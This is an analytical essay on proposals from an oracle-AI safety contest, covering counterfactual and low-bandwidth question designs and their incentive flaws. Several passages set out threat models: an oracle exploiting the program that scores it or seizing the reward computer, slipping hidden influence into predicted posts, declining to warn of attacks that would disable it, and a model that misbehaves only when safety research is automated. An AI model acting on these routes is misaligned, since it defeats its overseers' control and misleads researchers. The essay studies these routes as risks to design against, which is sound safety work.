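One entrant applied the same idea to lawmaking. A country chooses 100 people at random to discuss a proposed law with experts, interested parties and one another for two days every fortnight. After a fixed number of meetings, they vote on several versions of the law, approving as many as they like. The counterfactual oracle predicts the votes and is penalized for each one it gets wrong. The entrant based the proposal on the Irish citizens' assembly of 2016, in which 99 randomly chosen people considered abortion.

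The entrant hoped the result would approximate what a wise person would decide, since it reflects what a society thinks once some of its members have had time to study a question. They thought this approach suited moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, better than technical ones about tax rates. They considered it fairly safe because the oracle would be predicting a law that people were going to pass anyway.

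They were less comfortable with using an AI in lawmaking, and preferred to use the question to test whether an AI had "Human like Morality". But a correct answer shows only that the oracle can predict how people will vote. An oracle indifferent to human welfare would give the same answer, because it is rewarded only for accuracy.

The random selection of members also limits how precise the test can be. If 60% of the population would approve a law after such discussions, the number of approvals among 100 randomly chosen people would typically differ from 60 by about five. Without information about who will be chosen, an oracle cannot reliably predict the number more closely than that, however accurate its model of the public.

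### The earthquake alarm

In another entry, a low-bandwidth oracle answers "yes" or "no" when asked whether an earthquake of a given size will strike a given area within a given time. If it answers "no" or fails to answer in time, people shut it down and give it no reward. If it answers "yes", they wait to see whether the earthquake comes. The oracle receives 1/p − 1 if it does and −1 if it doesn't, where p is a threshold that people choose in advance.

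Let q be the probability of the earthquake. The expected payment for "yes" is

q × (1/p − 1) − (1 − q) = q/p − 1

Answering "no" always gives a reward of zero, so "yes" is the better answer only when the event's probability, q, is greater than the threshold p. With p = 0.1, a correct "yes" gives a reward of 9 and a false one gives −1. If the probability of an earthquake is 0.05, "yes" has an expected reward of 0.05/0.1 − 1 = −0.5, so the oracle answers "no". If the probability is 0.2, the expected reward is 0.2/0.1 − 1 = 1, so it answers "yes".

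The entrant did not say how to choose p, but it could be based on the costs of an evacuation. If clearing an area costs $1 million and would save $10 million in the event of an earthquake, evacuation is worthwhile when the probability of an earthquake exceeds one in ten, so p should be 0.1. Because the Oracle answers only yes or no, it would give the same "yes" for an 11% risk and a 99% risk.

People can act on this alarm without spoiling its score, even though the oracle has no erasure, because they score it on the earthquake itself rather than on the number of deaths. The earthquake will happen whether or not they leave. The entrant extended the idea to volcanoes and asteroid impacts, as other disasters that the answer cannot affect. Asteroid impacts may not qualify, because a warning could lead people to deflect the asteroid. If an impact had a probability of 0.9 without a warning, but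 an attempt at deflection would cut this to 0.05, then answering "yes" would have an expected score of −0.5. The oracle would do better to answer "no", which would leave the probability of impact at 0.9.

Wei Dai's "Evacuation!" avoids that mistake by rewarding the oracle for the good its warning does. The low-bandwidth oracle chooses which neighbourhoods to evacuate, and at the end of the period people reward it according to the actual costs and benefits, so a warning that saves lives gets a higher reward than no warning. But people have to estimate what would have happened to the residents if they had stayed, which is harder than looking up whether an earthquake occurred.

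The list of possible answers is also long. Wei Dai allowed any combination of neighbourhoods, so 1,000 neighbourhoods would give the oracle 1,000 yes-or-no choices, or 1,000 bits. Limiting the answer to at most three neighbourhoods would reduce this to about 27 bits, but it would then be impossible to clear a whole city.

### Crimes that people prevent

Wei Dai's "Pre-crime" asks a counterfactual oracle to predict crimes so that people can stop them. When an erasure hides the predictions from people, a program scores them against a database of the crimes that occurred. The question suits the counterfactual design well because the oracle is scored only on these hidden predictions, so its score doesn't drop when the police act on a warning.

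The prize Armstrong gave for predicting crime was in the low-bandwidth category, so he presumably meant it for "Pre-Crime 2", Wei Dai's separate entry about where to look for evidence.

The list of crimes describes a month in which nobody received a warning. If the police use it to arrest a burglar on Monday, they should no longer expect the burglary he would have committed on Thursday, and his associates may also change their plans. The early predictions are the most reliable, and each successful intervention makes the later ones less so. When a predicted crime does not happen, the police cannot tell whether they prevented it or the oracle was wrong, because its accuracy can be checked only in erased episodes.

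The oracle is rewarded for predicting crimes that will appear in the database, so it gains nothing by predicting one that nobody will discover or report. If the police record more crime in some districts because they patrol them more heavily, they will return to the same districts when they follow accurate predictions.

### Disasters that end the scoring

Wei Dai pointed out a more serious omission in "Pre-crime". The oracle has no reason to predict a crime that disables it or the system that scores it. Such crimes might include an attack on the oracle, the release of an unauthorised AI or a catastrophic physics experiment, and they are among the crimes people would most want to know about. In another entry in *Contest*, about predicting future publications, he warned that the same limitation could create "a false sense of security" about disasters.

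The conditional reward described earlier for the funder's teams can greatly distort a forecast. Condition C is that the scoring system survives, so the oracle's best forecast applies only to worlds where it does. Suppose there is a 10% chance of an attack this month, and nine attacks in ten would destroy the scoring system. After an erasure, there is a 90% chance of no attack, a 1% chance of a failed attack and a 9% chance that nothing is left to give the reward. The oracle therefore puts the probability of an attack at 1/91, or about 1.1%, rather than 10%.

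The earthquake alarm has the same fault. With p = 0.1 and a 20% chance of an earthquake, answering "yes" normally has an expected reward of 1 point. But if three in four earthquakes would destroy the oracle before it received its 9 points, the expected reward would fall to 0.05 × 9 − 0.8 = −0.35, and the oracle would answer "no".

A commenter first suggested that the oracle's box could destroy itself if anyone tampered with it after an erasure, leaving the oracle with a default reward. Wei Dai replied that this would give the oracle no reason to predict the attack. The commenter then proposed rewarding the oracle immediately as if an attack had happened. If there had been no attack and people could still change the reward, they would correct it later. A successful attack would prevent the correction, but the oracle would already have the right reward.

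This restores the honest forecast of 10% for an oracle that cares directly about its reward. Wei Dai thought it would fail for an oracle produced by machine learning, because training can continue only in worlds where the oracle survives, and in those worlds a prediction of a successful attack is always wrong. Training would therefore teach the oracle not to make such predictions, whatever reward it had briefly received in worlds where the attack succeeded.

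The discussion led him to a partial solution. Unless an attack is certain to succeed, the oracle will sometimes have a reason to predict a failed attack, which people can treat as a warning. They would have to remember that the real attack might be very likely to succeed. In the example above, the 1.1% forecast covers only failed attacks, and the actual danger is about nine times as large.

The commenter next suggested deciding at random, after each erasure, how much to spend on preventing an attack that week, and asking the oracle about the amount. The comment is brief, but the idea seems to be that when an attack is likely, the worlds where the scoring system survives will more often have large budgets. Suppose a coin toss decides between a small and a large security budget, and the scoring system survives an attack 20% of the time with the small budget and 80% with the large one. If an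 attack is certain, four-fifths of the surviving worlds will have the large budget, so the oracle will forecast an 80% chance of a large budget instead of 50%. This method uses the bias towards surviving worlds instead of trying to remove it, which answers part of Wei Dai's objection about training. Smaller risks change the forecast much less, however. A 10% chance of an attack would raise it only to about 51.6%.

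To make the protection strong enough, the commenter suggested buying "erasure insurance", which would pay out only after an erasure and could therefore provide a great deal of money for a small premium. The payout might be enough to influence even global physics experiments. If that was still too little, people could redefine an erasure as the astronomically unlikely event that a random string was a useful proof that P = NP. Such a proof would show that computers can quickly solve every problem whose solution they can quickly check, so people would have enormous power in every erased world. The commenter admitted that even the oracle might have trouble predicting such a world. Insurance has a milder form of the same drawback, because a forecast for a world with generously funded guards is less useful for predicting which attacks will succeed in a world without them.

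## Asking for work that people would have done

A counterfactual oracle can predict both events and documents. People commit to doing a piece of work if the oracle's answer is erased, and ask the oracle what they would produce. If the answer isn't erased, they read it straight away and don't have to do the work.

In *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!*, Armstrong gave Wei Dai the counterfactual prize for this idea, without singling out one entry. The idea best fits two of Wei Dai's six counterfactual entries, one about posts on a research forum and a broader one called "Plagiarize the future". It more loosely fits "Superintelligent Agents", where the oracle predicts a committee's decisions, and hardly fits "Hacking/phishing assistant", where the oracle predicts how a target would respond to a message.

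### The best posts of the next three months

Wei Dai's first entry in *Contest* asks the oracle to predict the *n* best posts of some future period on the AI Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Readers' votes determine each post's score, called karma. Wei Dai left the number and the period open. For example, a research team might ask on 1 January for the ten best posts of the next three months, with an erasure probability of 1%.

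1. The oracle writes ten posts, and a random device decides whether to erase them.
2. In 99 cases out of 100, there is no erasure. The episode ends with a reward of zero, and the team reads the ten posts that afternoon.
3. In the remaining case, the system hides the posts. Researchers go on writing and voting until the end of March. A program then finds the ten real posts with the most karma, and a machine learning model measures how similar the oracle's ten are to them. The closer the match, the higher the reward.

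If the predictions are good, the team has ideas in January that the field would otherwise have reached by the end of March. It can then ask for posts from the next three months, written by researchers who have already read the first ten.

Suppose researchers need a month to absorb each batch. A round takes one month without an erasure and three months with one, so with a 1% chance of erasure the average is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 3 = 1.02 months. Each round delivers three months of posts, which makes research about 2.9 times as fast. With a 50% chance of erasure, the average round would take two months and research would be only 1.5 times as fast. These figures are upper limits because they assume that predicted posts are as good as the real ones and that only reading takes time.

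Rare erasures also mean that people hardly ever check the oracle. At a 1% erasure rate, the team would expect one scored batch in about eight and a half years. An oracle would learn almost nothing from those scores alone, so its makers would have to train it on the past. For instance, they could show it everything up to the end of 2017 and ask for the best posts of early 2018. The old posts would be a good standard because nobody had read an oracle's version of them. Wei Dai wondered for a while whether questions like his were just a roundabout form of supervised learning, in which a system is trained on examples with known answers.

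The entry should be more careful about when the program reads the karma. If it does so on 31 March, a post from 30 March will have had a day to collect votes, while one from early January will have had almost three months, so the oracle should mostly predict January's posts. Waiting another month before counting votes would reduce this bias but lengthen the episode.

An erasure would also be news. If the forum expects ten posts from an oracle and none arrive, some of the most popular posts of the next three months may be about the missing answer. The oracle would correctly predict these posts, but they would be useless to a reader in the ordinary case, where the answer isn't erased. A team that used its oracle quietly would avoid most of this problem.

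### What a similarity score rewards

Even an excellent prediction of a post would not match the real one word for word, so people need to score predictions with a measure that gives partial credit. The choice of measure affects what the oracle writes.

Suppose the most popular post will be about one of two topics, with equal probability. A predicted post on a single topic gets a similarity of 0.9 if the real post is on that topic and 0.2 if it is on the other, so it averages 0.55. A post that mixes the two topics gets 0.6 either way, so the oracle writes the mixture, which nobody would have written. If one topic had a 60% chance, a post on that topic alone would average 0.62, and the oracle would write that instead.

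The same pressure works against original ideas. Breakthroughs are hard to predict, and including one that has only a small chance of appearing usually lowers the expected similarity. The safest prediction is that people who write often will continue current debates. Those posts may be useful, but they are the ones readers could most easily have anticipated.

A similarity score can also miss the part of a post that matters. For example, a 2,000-word argument might depend on one inequality. If the oracle writes "greater" where the real post says "less", the argument fails even though almost all the words match. Unless the model comparing the posts can follow the argument, getting that word right barely improves the oracle's score. Readers would have to check every step as carefully as they would a stranger's work.

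Alternatively, the oracle could assign a probability to each possible text, and people could score it on the logarithm of the probability it gave to the text that actually appeared, which is a proper scoring rule. People would then read a text drawn at random according to those probabilities. In the example, they would get a post on one topic or the other rather than a mixture, and a breakthrough with a 5% chance would appear in about one draw in twenty.

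### Testing the safety claim

Wei Dai considered his question safe because the oracle would only show people posts "similar to what we would have written ourselves". But he immediately saw that if the similarity model was not secure, the oracle might write something that attacked it, and people might have to use a simpler measure instead.

This could happen in two ways. In the milder one, the oracle writes a text that the model wrongly rates as very similar to almost anything. Since the oracle writes its answer before anyone knows whether there will be an erasure, the team would receive the same text in the ordinary case. It would probably be useless to them rather than harmful, because it is written to fool a program. In the more serious one, the text exploits a fault in the software and takes control of the computer that assigns the reward. Even though no human reads the answer after an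 erasure, the machine that processes it has to withstand whatever the oracle writes.

A simpler measure, such as counting the words that two texts share, would be harder to exploit but somewhat less useful. It is a poorer guide to meaning, so an oracle could score well by using the right words even if its reasoning were wrong.

The claim also depends on the oracle caring only about its score. The commenter wizzwizz4 called the entry "incredibly dangerous if the Oracle has any ulterior motives whatsoever", such as wanting future oracles to be better able to make the world resemble their answers. Such an oracle might write posts that encouraged researchers to rely on oracles more. It would have many ways to do so, because many different posts are about equally similar to the real one. If it could choose between two equally good wordings once every 20 words, ten posts of 2,000 words each would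 give it 1,000 free choices. The episodes are supposed to rule out such motives, but wizzwizz4 was asking whether anyone could build an AI that had no goal besides its score, and nobody replied.

Even an honest prediction can be unsafe if the text it predicts is unsafe. Chris_Leong asked what would happen if another AI would have written some of the posts to manipulate readers. The oracle would reproduce those posts faithfully, because it is rewarded for matching them. Wei Dai answered that if this was a realistic concern for the period in question, people could replace the Alignment Forum with something more secure, such as a research team's private forum.

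A private forum keeps out strangers, but its members still read outside sources and may repeat a manipulative argument in their own words. It has fewer writers, so there is less to predict. The team also has to judge the danger in advance, for the whole period and for a world it will probably never see. After cousin_it raised a broader version of Chris_Leong's concern, about messages from a future hostile AI, Wei Dai said he had not at first realised how general the concern was.

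Reading research before anyone has done it also has less dramatic drawbacks. The supposed author of a predicted post can't answer questions or correct mistakes, because they haven't had the idea yet. The post also lacks votes and critical replies, although the team could ask the oracle to predict those too. If a post reports an experiment, its results are guesses about what the experiment would show, however precise the numbers look. A reader who treats them as data is misled, even without any intent on the oracle's part.

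### Plagiarizing the future

"Plagiarize the future" extends the question to articles in any future publication, such as a newspaper, journal or blog. Wei Dai suggested using them to prepare for disasters, advance any field of research or make money. He treated the entry as a generalisation of his first one, so the Oracle's answer would again be scored on its similarity to what was actually published.

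The value of the answer depends on the publication requested. Next month's newspaper mostly reports events, so the oracle's version would be a forecast, and it would go out of date as people acted on it. A proof or an argument in next year's journal would still hold after everyone had read it. However, a journal can take many months to publish a paper, so much of next year's issue may already exist as manuscripts. The oracle would let readers see those papers sooner, but the research would already have been done.

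The title is also fairly literal. If the predictions are good, some scientists will find their unwritten papers in circulation, with results they were still working towards. Someone would have to decide who deserves the credit and whether the scientists should finish the work. This matters in practice because the oracle forecasts what people would publish after an erasure. If its regular use discouraged scientists from starting long projects, it would have less to predict.

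A wider choice of publications also makes Chris_Leong's problem harder. Almost anyone can start a blog or place an article on a website, so more people and AIs could put text into the predicted future. The private forum was an attempt to reduce the number who could.

### Work that people commission only after an erasure

The forum would exist with or without an oracle, but other questions rely on work that people would do only after an erasure. The essay on coffee suggested to a newcomer in *Contest* is one example, because people would hire the expert only if an erasure occurred.

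This makes the questions cheap. If the expert charges $5,000 and erasures happen 1% of the time, the average cost is $50 a question. The commenter who suggested it expected only human-level performance, but people can raise that level by spending more on the rare cases when they have to do the work. At the same erasure rate, a $2 million panel costs an average of $20,000 a question. The money must really be available, because if the likely result is a hurried essay from a single underpaid expert, the oracle will predict that essay.

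Another entrant wanted to know what they themselves would conclude about a problem after thinking about it for ten years. The entrant didn't specify an oracle or a score, but the same method would supply both. After an erasure, the entrant would spend ten years on the problem and write down their conclusions, and a program would compare these with the oracle's prediction. If the probability of erasure were 1%, the entrant would spend an average of about five weeks thinking per question.

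The main difficulty is that few people would keep working on a problem for ten years because a random device told them to. If they gave up in the second year, the oracle would predict what they wrote after giving up. A commitment from ten people to work for one year would be more believable, but they might make less progress if the problem needs one long line of thought rather than many short ones.

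The same approach does not work for every question about research. Building on Wei Dai's question about the best future posts, one entrant proposed asking about the best past ones, in case people had overlooked a major insight. But past posts already exist, so there is no text to predict, and their karma would not reflect an insight that people had overlooked. Scoring the answer would require a new judgement of the old posts, which the entry did not provide.

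### Books and treaties scored by their effects

Some entrants asked for human work but scored it on what it achieved. One wanted to commission a book or screenplay that would raise public support for research into greatly extending human life. The oracle would predict the finished work, and its reward would be either the change in public opinion, measured by polls before and after publication, or the income from book or cinema ticket sales.

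This score gives the oracle no reason to predict the book well or even to write a book. After an erasure, nobody reads the oracle's version. The hired writer finishes their own book and the public reads that, so its sales are the same whatever the oracle wrote. In the earlier notation, the reward is I_E multiplied by a quantity that does not depend on the answer *o*, so every answer has the same expected reward.

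Publishing the oracle's version after an erasure and counting its sales would give the oracle a reason to write well, but it would also remove the protection that the erasure was meant to provide. The oracle's reward would depend on how its words affected a large audience, so anything that swayed that audience would be rewarded, including false promises of a cure. A score based on likeness avoids this because the oracle has to match a text that a person wrote without its influence. The writer may also be trying to persuade readers, but the oracle gains nothing by being more persuasive than the writer.

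The table compares the entries by what people would measure after an erasure.

| Predicted work | Measure | Does the oracle's answer affect the measure? |
|---|---|---|
| Best forum posts | Similarity to the posts with the most karma | Yes, through the comparison alone |
| Future articles | Similarity to the published articles | Yes, through the comparison alone |
| Essay on coffee | Similarity to the expert's essay | Yes, through the comparison alone |
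| Book or screenplay | Sales or a change in public opinion | Only if the public reads the oracle's version |
| Nuclear arms agreement | Number of signatories or a change in forecasts | Only if negotiators read the oracle's draft |

In a later entry for the low-bandwidth oracle, the entrant recognised part of the danger, writing that the first version risked letting the oracle "sneak in subversive messages". In the new version, people would commission several screenplays and the oracle would only rank them by expected impact. They would then try to make the film, and reward the oracle according to ticket sales or polls. Ranking five screenplays allows 120 answers, or about seven bits, and every word the audience hears comes from a human writer. The entrant accepted that the film might have less impact as a result.

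The treaty proposals have the same fault as the screenplay. In one, a counterfactual oracle drafts the nuclear arms agreement most likely to achieve a goal such as smaller arsenals or a lower risk of an accidental launch. Its reward could be based on the number of countries that sign. But countries can't sign a draft that nobody has seen, so diplomats would have to read it even after an erasure, and the oracle would be rewarded for persuading them.

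For goals that are harder to count, the entrant suggested using the change in Metaculus's median forecast, for example on whether a major nuclear accident would happen before 2022. That would reward a treaty for reassuring forecasters, so a treaty that made accidents less likely in ways outsiders could not see would score lower than one that sounded impressive but did little.

A more elaborate version used four oracles. Three counterfactual oracles would each draft an international agreement, with goals such as preventing starvation, detecting more asteroids or raising economic growth. A low-bandwidth oracle would choose the draft most likely to achieve its goal, and the oracle that wrote it would be rewarded. If the goals differ, the draft with the easiest goal has an advantage however well the others are written. The final choice conveys less than two bits of information, but this does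 not make the drafts safe, because each is a long text by an oracle that is rewarded if its draft is chosen. The entrant suspected that using so many oracles broke the rules and invited Armstrong to strike out the entry.

Scoring on likeness would also fix the treaty question. The oracle would predict the agreement that negotiators would reach without it, and a program would compare the prediction with the real text. But a treaty loses some of its value when people read it early, because it reveals what each side will eventually concede. A government that sees its own concessions in the draft will try to avoid them, and one that reads the draft in secret will know how far it can push the other side. An essay on coffee doesn't have this problem, since reading it doesn't change its subject.

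### How new the idea was

Wei Dai was unsure whether his first entry was new, because it was close to three existing ideas. One was Paul Christiano's "human in the counterfactual loop", in which a machine does what a person would have done if consulted, and occasionally does consult the person. The others were imitation learning, in which a system learns to copy human behaviour, and apprenticeship learning, in which it learns a task from an expert's demonstrations.

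He also asked how his method compared with a generative adversarial network, a pair of models in which one produces imitations and the other is trained to distinguish them from real examples. The second model judges whether a person could have written a post, while a similarity score measures how close the post is to the one a person did write. This difference matters for the problem of mixed topics, because a blend of two topics might score well on similarity but fail to pass as human writing. Both methods rely on a trained model as the judge, so an attack on that model could defeat either.

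Wei Dai wished that someone who knew the area better would write a review of the scattered work on imitating humans. Armstrong replied that he was not yet sure how the ideas were related and might think about it later. The prize suggests he valued the entry's usefulness more than its novelty.

### From oracles to language models

Within a year of the deadline, people were discussing a version of Wei Dai's question for a kind of AI that already existed. On 28 July 2020, a LessWrong user quoted his entry and asked what could go wrong if people gave the task to "GPT-N", an imagined successor to GPT-3, the large language model OpenAI had just released. Such a model learns to predict the next fragment of a text. Given the opening of a forum post, it writes a likely continuation.

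The user proposed giving GPT-N an opening that announced a series of posts on how to inspect the reasoning of complex AI models with the methods that staff at MIRI and OpenAI found most promising. If GPT-N wrote as well as a team of experts, it might write the series and automate part of safety research.

One reader gave the opening to a language model and posted the first result. The text began with a promise to compare the various methods, but then defined artificial intelligence in three ways and recommended Wikipedia. The reader cut it off where a paragraph repeated the previous one. The tone was fairly close to that of a forum post, but the text contained almost no research.

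Other replies concerned stronger models. One commenter pointed out that a post could be dangerous because of its subject, even if the model had no bad intentions. For instance, a detailed account of how a hostile AI might take over the world could give terrorists a usable plan. The same commenter suggested asking the model to rebut every post, to find out whether a convincing argument was also sound. Another feared that researchers would gradually come to choose projects based on texts that were good predictions but not good ideas. A third described a model that had learned to imitate human writing almost perfectly, except when replying to people trying to automate safety research, and said ordinary tests might never reveal the exception.

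Prompting a model also differs from using Wei Dai's oracle, which predicts what people will actually publish. A prompted model continues a text as though someone had written it, however unlikely that was. A later discussion gave the example of a fusion reactor whose design could also serve as a bomb. Suppose 99% of the people who invent it notice the danger and keep quiet, while the other 1% publish instructions. A model given the opening words of such instructions will continue as one of the careless 1% would. Wei Dai's oracle would more likely predict that no such article appears.

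Prompts can also fail when the answer is honest. According to another later post, the heading "A solution to the alignment problem" would never get a real solution from a model that only imitates its training text. The model predicts what a person would write under that heading, and people who have used such headings have not had a solution. Even if the model had learned more physics than any human knows, its output would leave out the extra knowledge, since no human author would have known it. The commenter had seen the same limit in the coffee essay, but a prompt has no erased case in which people can spend $2 million on a better standard.

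Language models also lack the erasure in another way. If people publish a model's posts on the forum and train the next model on it, the second model learns partly to predict the first. Chris_Leong's question about posts by another AI then applies to every later round of training, even if no one is trying to manipulate anyone.

The limit to human ability applies only to models trained purely to imitate people. Developers can train a model further by rewarding answers that pass a test or please raters. In the 2020 discussion, one participant predicted that GPT-N would become superhumanly persuasive. Another replied that GPT-3 was trained to predict text, not to win approval, but that a model trained on approval might learn to please the crowd. Approval measures a text's effect on its readers, as ticket sales did for the screenplay, so training on it removes the protection of scoring text by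 its likeness to human work.

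## Choosing from a list: crimes, flaws in plans and research directions

A low-bandwidth oracle can tell people where to look, though it can't write their research for them. Both entries that shared the low-bandwidth prize use the oracle this way. One uses it to direct people to the most promising criticism of a plan, and the other to direct police to evidence of a serious crime. People then do the work themselves, and the oracle's reward depends on what they think of the result.

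### Plan Criticism

William_S's entry in *Contest* is for people who have a plan for building an AI that pursues the goals they intend, but fear they have missed a flaw in the plan.

1. They list lines of thought that might expose a problem, such as open questions, criticisms and ways the plan could fail.
2. The oracle picks one line, and they pick another at random.
3. They spend a fixed period thinking about both.
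4. They judge which was more useful. A line that exposes a fatal problem nobody had noticed counts as very useful.
5. The oracle earns its reward if they prefer its line.

As in Armstrong's example of choosing a team to fund, the random alternative gives people something to compare the oracle's choice with. Armstrong and O'Rourke give a formula for lists that people can rank in full afterwards, such as shares after a week of trading. If the list L has |L| items and the oracle's choice finishes in place r, the reward is

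R = (|L| − r) / (|L| − 1)

The best item gets a reward of 1 and the worst gets 0. Ranking 200 lines of thought this way would require people to pursue all 200. The item in place r beats |L| − r of the |L| − 1 others, so the fraction in the formula is its chance of beating one of them drawn at random. If the judges are consistent, William_S's method therefore gives the same average reward, and people pursue only two lines.

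The formula also shows that the reward barely separates the best line from other good ones. On a list of 200, the best line always wins and the tenth best wins about 95% of the time. If the best line reveals a fatal flaw and the tenth corrects a detail, the oracle gains only about five percentage points by choosing the fatal flaw. An oracle that calculates its expected reward would still choose it, but one that had learned from a few hundred verdicts might never have learned to prefer it. Calling the fatal flaw very useful doesn't help, because the margin of victory doesn't count, as with the funder's teams. Instead of rewarding the margin, people could require the oracle's line to beat 20 random ones. The tenth-best line would then succeed less than 40% of the time, but people would have to pursue 21 lines.

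The list may be a bigger limitation. People write down the problems they can already imagine, so if nobody has thought of a plan's fatal flaw, the list may not include any item that leads to it.

John_Maxwell suggested a way around this after the contest had closed. His oracle would highlight the part of an AI design that contains the most serious flaw. It would also highlight up to three paragraphs, from a huge collection of computer science papers and forum posts, that together come closest to identifying the flaw. He reasoned that an unforeseen flaw will probably resemble a problem people have met before, but that nobody can keep all those problems in mind. The oracle could add a hint from a fixed set, such as "this is just an analogy". His proposal removes the need to foresee the flaw, but makes the answer much longer. Choosing three paragraphs from ten million takes about 67 bits, compared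 with fewer than eight for one line out of 200. He didn't specify a reward.

A poor choice in "Plan Criticism" mostly wastes people's time, but it could do more harm by reassuring them. A team that sees the oracle as a brilliant critic may stop looking for flaws if the oracle leads them only to a small mistake. But the oracle was never asked whether the plan was sound, and it earns its full reward for pointing to a small mistake if the random line leads nowhere.

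### Pre-Crime 2

Wei Dai proposes asking the oracle where to find evidence of the most serious crime that anyone is committing or planning. Each answer gives coordinates on Earth and a place to look there, such as a basement or a browser history. Police search that place. If they find enough evidence, they search the suspects more intrusively, and the oracle earns a reward based on the seriousness of the crime they uncover.

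The question in "Pre-Crime 2" suits an oracle whose answers people read, as the earthquake alarm does, because naming a basement doesn't affect whether there is a bomb in it. The entry also partly fixes a problem with "Pre-crime", where the oracle had no reason to predict an attack that would disable it. In "Pre-Crime 2", police search before the attack, so an oracle that reveals a plot against itself can still earn its reward if they stop the plot in time.

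However, the oracle loses no points when police search an innocent person's home. Suppose a murder plot is worth 100 points and a plot to release a deadly virus is worth 10,000. At one address there is a 90% chance of finding a murder plot, and at another a 1% chance of finding the virus plot. The expected rewards are 90 and 100, so the oracle names the second address, where there is a 99% chance that the search finds nothing. If each fruitless search lost the oracle 50 points, the expected rewards would be 85 and 50.5, and it would name the first. The size of the penalty therefore determines how many innocent people the police may search in exchange for a small chance of preventing a catastrophe.

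The list also needs a blank answer, because without one the oracle has to send police somewhere even when it has no good lead. Armstrong and O'Rourke include a blank when they define good questions for this design. Suppose a blank earns zero and the best lead has a 20% chance of being a murder plot. With the penalty, naming that lead has an expected reward of 20 − 40 = −20, so the oracle leaves the answer blank.

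Wei Dai wrote that the scheme could implement a "minimally intrusive police state", perhaps to minimize existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster). Police would enter one home per question instead of watching everyone. If a few people could one day make a catastrophic weapon in a basement, it would be very valuable to be able to find it without constant surveillance.

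But an oracle that can single out one browser history among billions has to know a lot about people's private lives. It must either infer their secrets from public data or use government surveillance data, in which case much of the intrusion has already happened before the police act. In the discussion of the entry about lost bitcoin passwords, one participant noted that an oracle that guessed passwords by modelling their owners' minds would need all the data on the internet, which would be risky. "Pre-Crime 2" needs at least that much knowledge about every person.

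The oracle can't explain its answers either. In many countries, police must give a judge reasons before they search a home, but a low-bandwidth oracle supplies only a location. A court would have to rely on the oracle's track record, and a good record with burglaries would be weak evidence of its accuracy on a kind of plot that nobody had seen before.

The government also decides which crimes are serious. If it gives more points for organizing a strike than for planning a murder, the oracle will help police find strike organizers. A precise search makes repression easier, because the police no longer have to disturb thousands of other people to find them.

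### How short the lists are

The entry doesn't say how finely to divide the Earth, so any bit count depends on an assumption. For example, dividing the Earth's surface of about 510 million square kilometres into squares 10 metres on a side gives 5.1 trillion squares. With 16 places to look in each square, there are about 82 trillion possible answers, and choosing one takes about 46 bits. Leaving out the oceans reduces this by less than two bits, while limiting the search to a city of 1,000 square kilometres reduces it to about 27 bits.

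These numbers are large compared with the roughly three bits in Armstrong's question about his friends, or the five bits that Armstrong and O'Rourke assume are safe in an example. The worldwide grid has about 2.5 trillion times as many answers as a five-bit list. Nobody knows, though, how short a dangerous message can be. If a character takes eight bits, 46 bits spell fewer than six characters, which is hardly enough to state an argument.

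Armstrong and O'Rourke describe two ways to make a list safe. People can make sure that no answer on it would lead to the oracle's escape, or they can estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter ones. For the worldwide grid, people couldn't use the first method by checking each answer, because that would take about 2.6 million years at one answer per second. They would have to argue instead that searching a place is safe wherever it is.

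The second way treats the answer as a message that does harm when someone reads it. In "Pre-Crime 2", the answer points to other material, and a single browser history may lead police to thousands of pages. The oracle can't write those pages, but it can choose the ones whose effect on readers gets it the most reward. The number of bits in the answer measures how selective it can be. Three bits let it find something as rare as one in eight, and 46 bits something as rare as one in 82 trillion. The same selectivity makes the oracle useful, because evidence of the world's most serious crime is extremely rare. A list short enough to be clearly safe would usually leave out the place that police need to find.

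The table gives bit counts for this entry and others in which people act on the oracle's choice. Most list sizes are assumptions, since the entrants rarely specified the size.

| What the oracle picks | Illustrative number of choices | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| A course of action ("Consequentialist") | 20 | 4.3 |
| A criticism to pursue ("Plan Criticism") | 200 | 7.6 |
| A paragraph worth studying | 2,000 | 11 |
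| An underrated comment ("Overlooked Comment") | 500,000 | 19 |
| A location and type of software bug ("Bug Finder") | 1 million lines, 8 types of bug | 23 |
| A place to search ("Pre-Crime 2") | 82 trillion | 46 |
| Ten favourite experiments | Any ten out of a million | 178 |

### Courses of action

"Consequentialist" has the shortest list in the table, and that list may be the most dangerous. People write a list of possible actions, and the oracle picks the one that will have the best consequences. They carry it out, wait, and reward the oracle according to a group of judges' opinion of the results. Wei Dai noted that this "kind of subsumes" his other low-bandwidth entries. For example, searching a basement and studying a bug could both go on the list.

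According to Armstrong and O'Rourke, the worst questions for this design are those where the oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely just by naming it. "Consequentialist" gives the oracle this power directly, because people do whatever it recommends. The judges then assess a world the action has changed, and the action may also have changed their minds.

Suppose a city can repair its water pipes or hold a festival, and the judges give their verdict after a year. Residents may still be talking about the festival, while few would notice that no pipes had burst. The oracle will recommend the festival even if the old pipes are certain to fail in the third year. Waiting longer would correct this mistake, but it would also delay finding out whether the oracle was any good. The method also has no random alternative, so the judges have to guess what the other actions would have achieved. cousin_it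 also pointed out that if a hostile AI is about to emerge, the oracle might favour whichever action lets that AI win.

Another entry in *Contest* scores the oracle with a statistic instead of judges. A country has privatized its prisons and asks the oracle which company will have the lowest reoffending rate over the next four years, weighted by the harm of the new crimes. After eight years, officials calculate the rate for prisoners released during the first four. The oracle's reward is minus this rate, so the highest possible reward is zero. With eight companies, the answer takes three bits.

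A reoffending rate is harder to influence through persuasion than a panel of judges, but it can still mislead. A company may have a low rate because it takes the least dangerous prisoners, or because it keeps the most dangerous ones locked up until the four years are over. The oracle would be correct to name that company even if it was bad at reforming prisoners. Assigning prisoners to companies at random would deal with the first problem, and counting everyone who entered prison during the period, instead of everyone who left, would reduce the second.

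The entrant suspected that insurance could achieve much the same thing without an oracle. The government would pay an insurer 1.03 times the expected cost of imprisoning a particular criminal again. The insurer would recommend a prison and pay the actual cost if the person reoffended, so it would have a financial reason to find out which prisons reduced reoffending.

### Bugs and overlooked comments

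"Bug Finder" is a question about the most serious bug in a program. The oracle names a location in the code and a type of bug, such as a buffer overflow, which writes data into memory reserved for something else. Experts search there for that type of bug, and the oracle's reward depends on how serious a bug they find.

Asking about bugs in a program is one of the safer questions, because the bug is already there and the experts can often demonstrate that it is real. Their ability still limits what the oracle tells them. If the worst bug takes six months to understand and they have a week, the oracle gets more reward for naming a less serious one they can understand in time. Wei Dai acknowledged that the answers could help attackers as well as defenders. Limiting the oracle to a short list doesn't prevent this, since the location of a security hole in a bank's software is as useful to a thief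 as it is to the bank.

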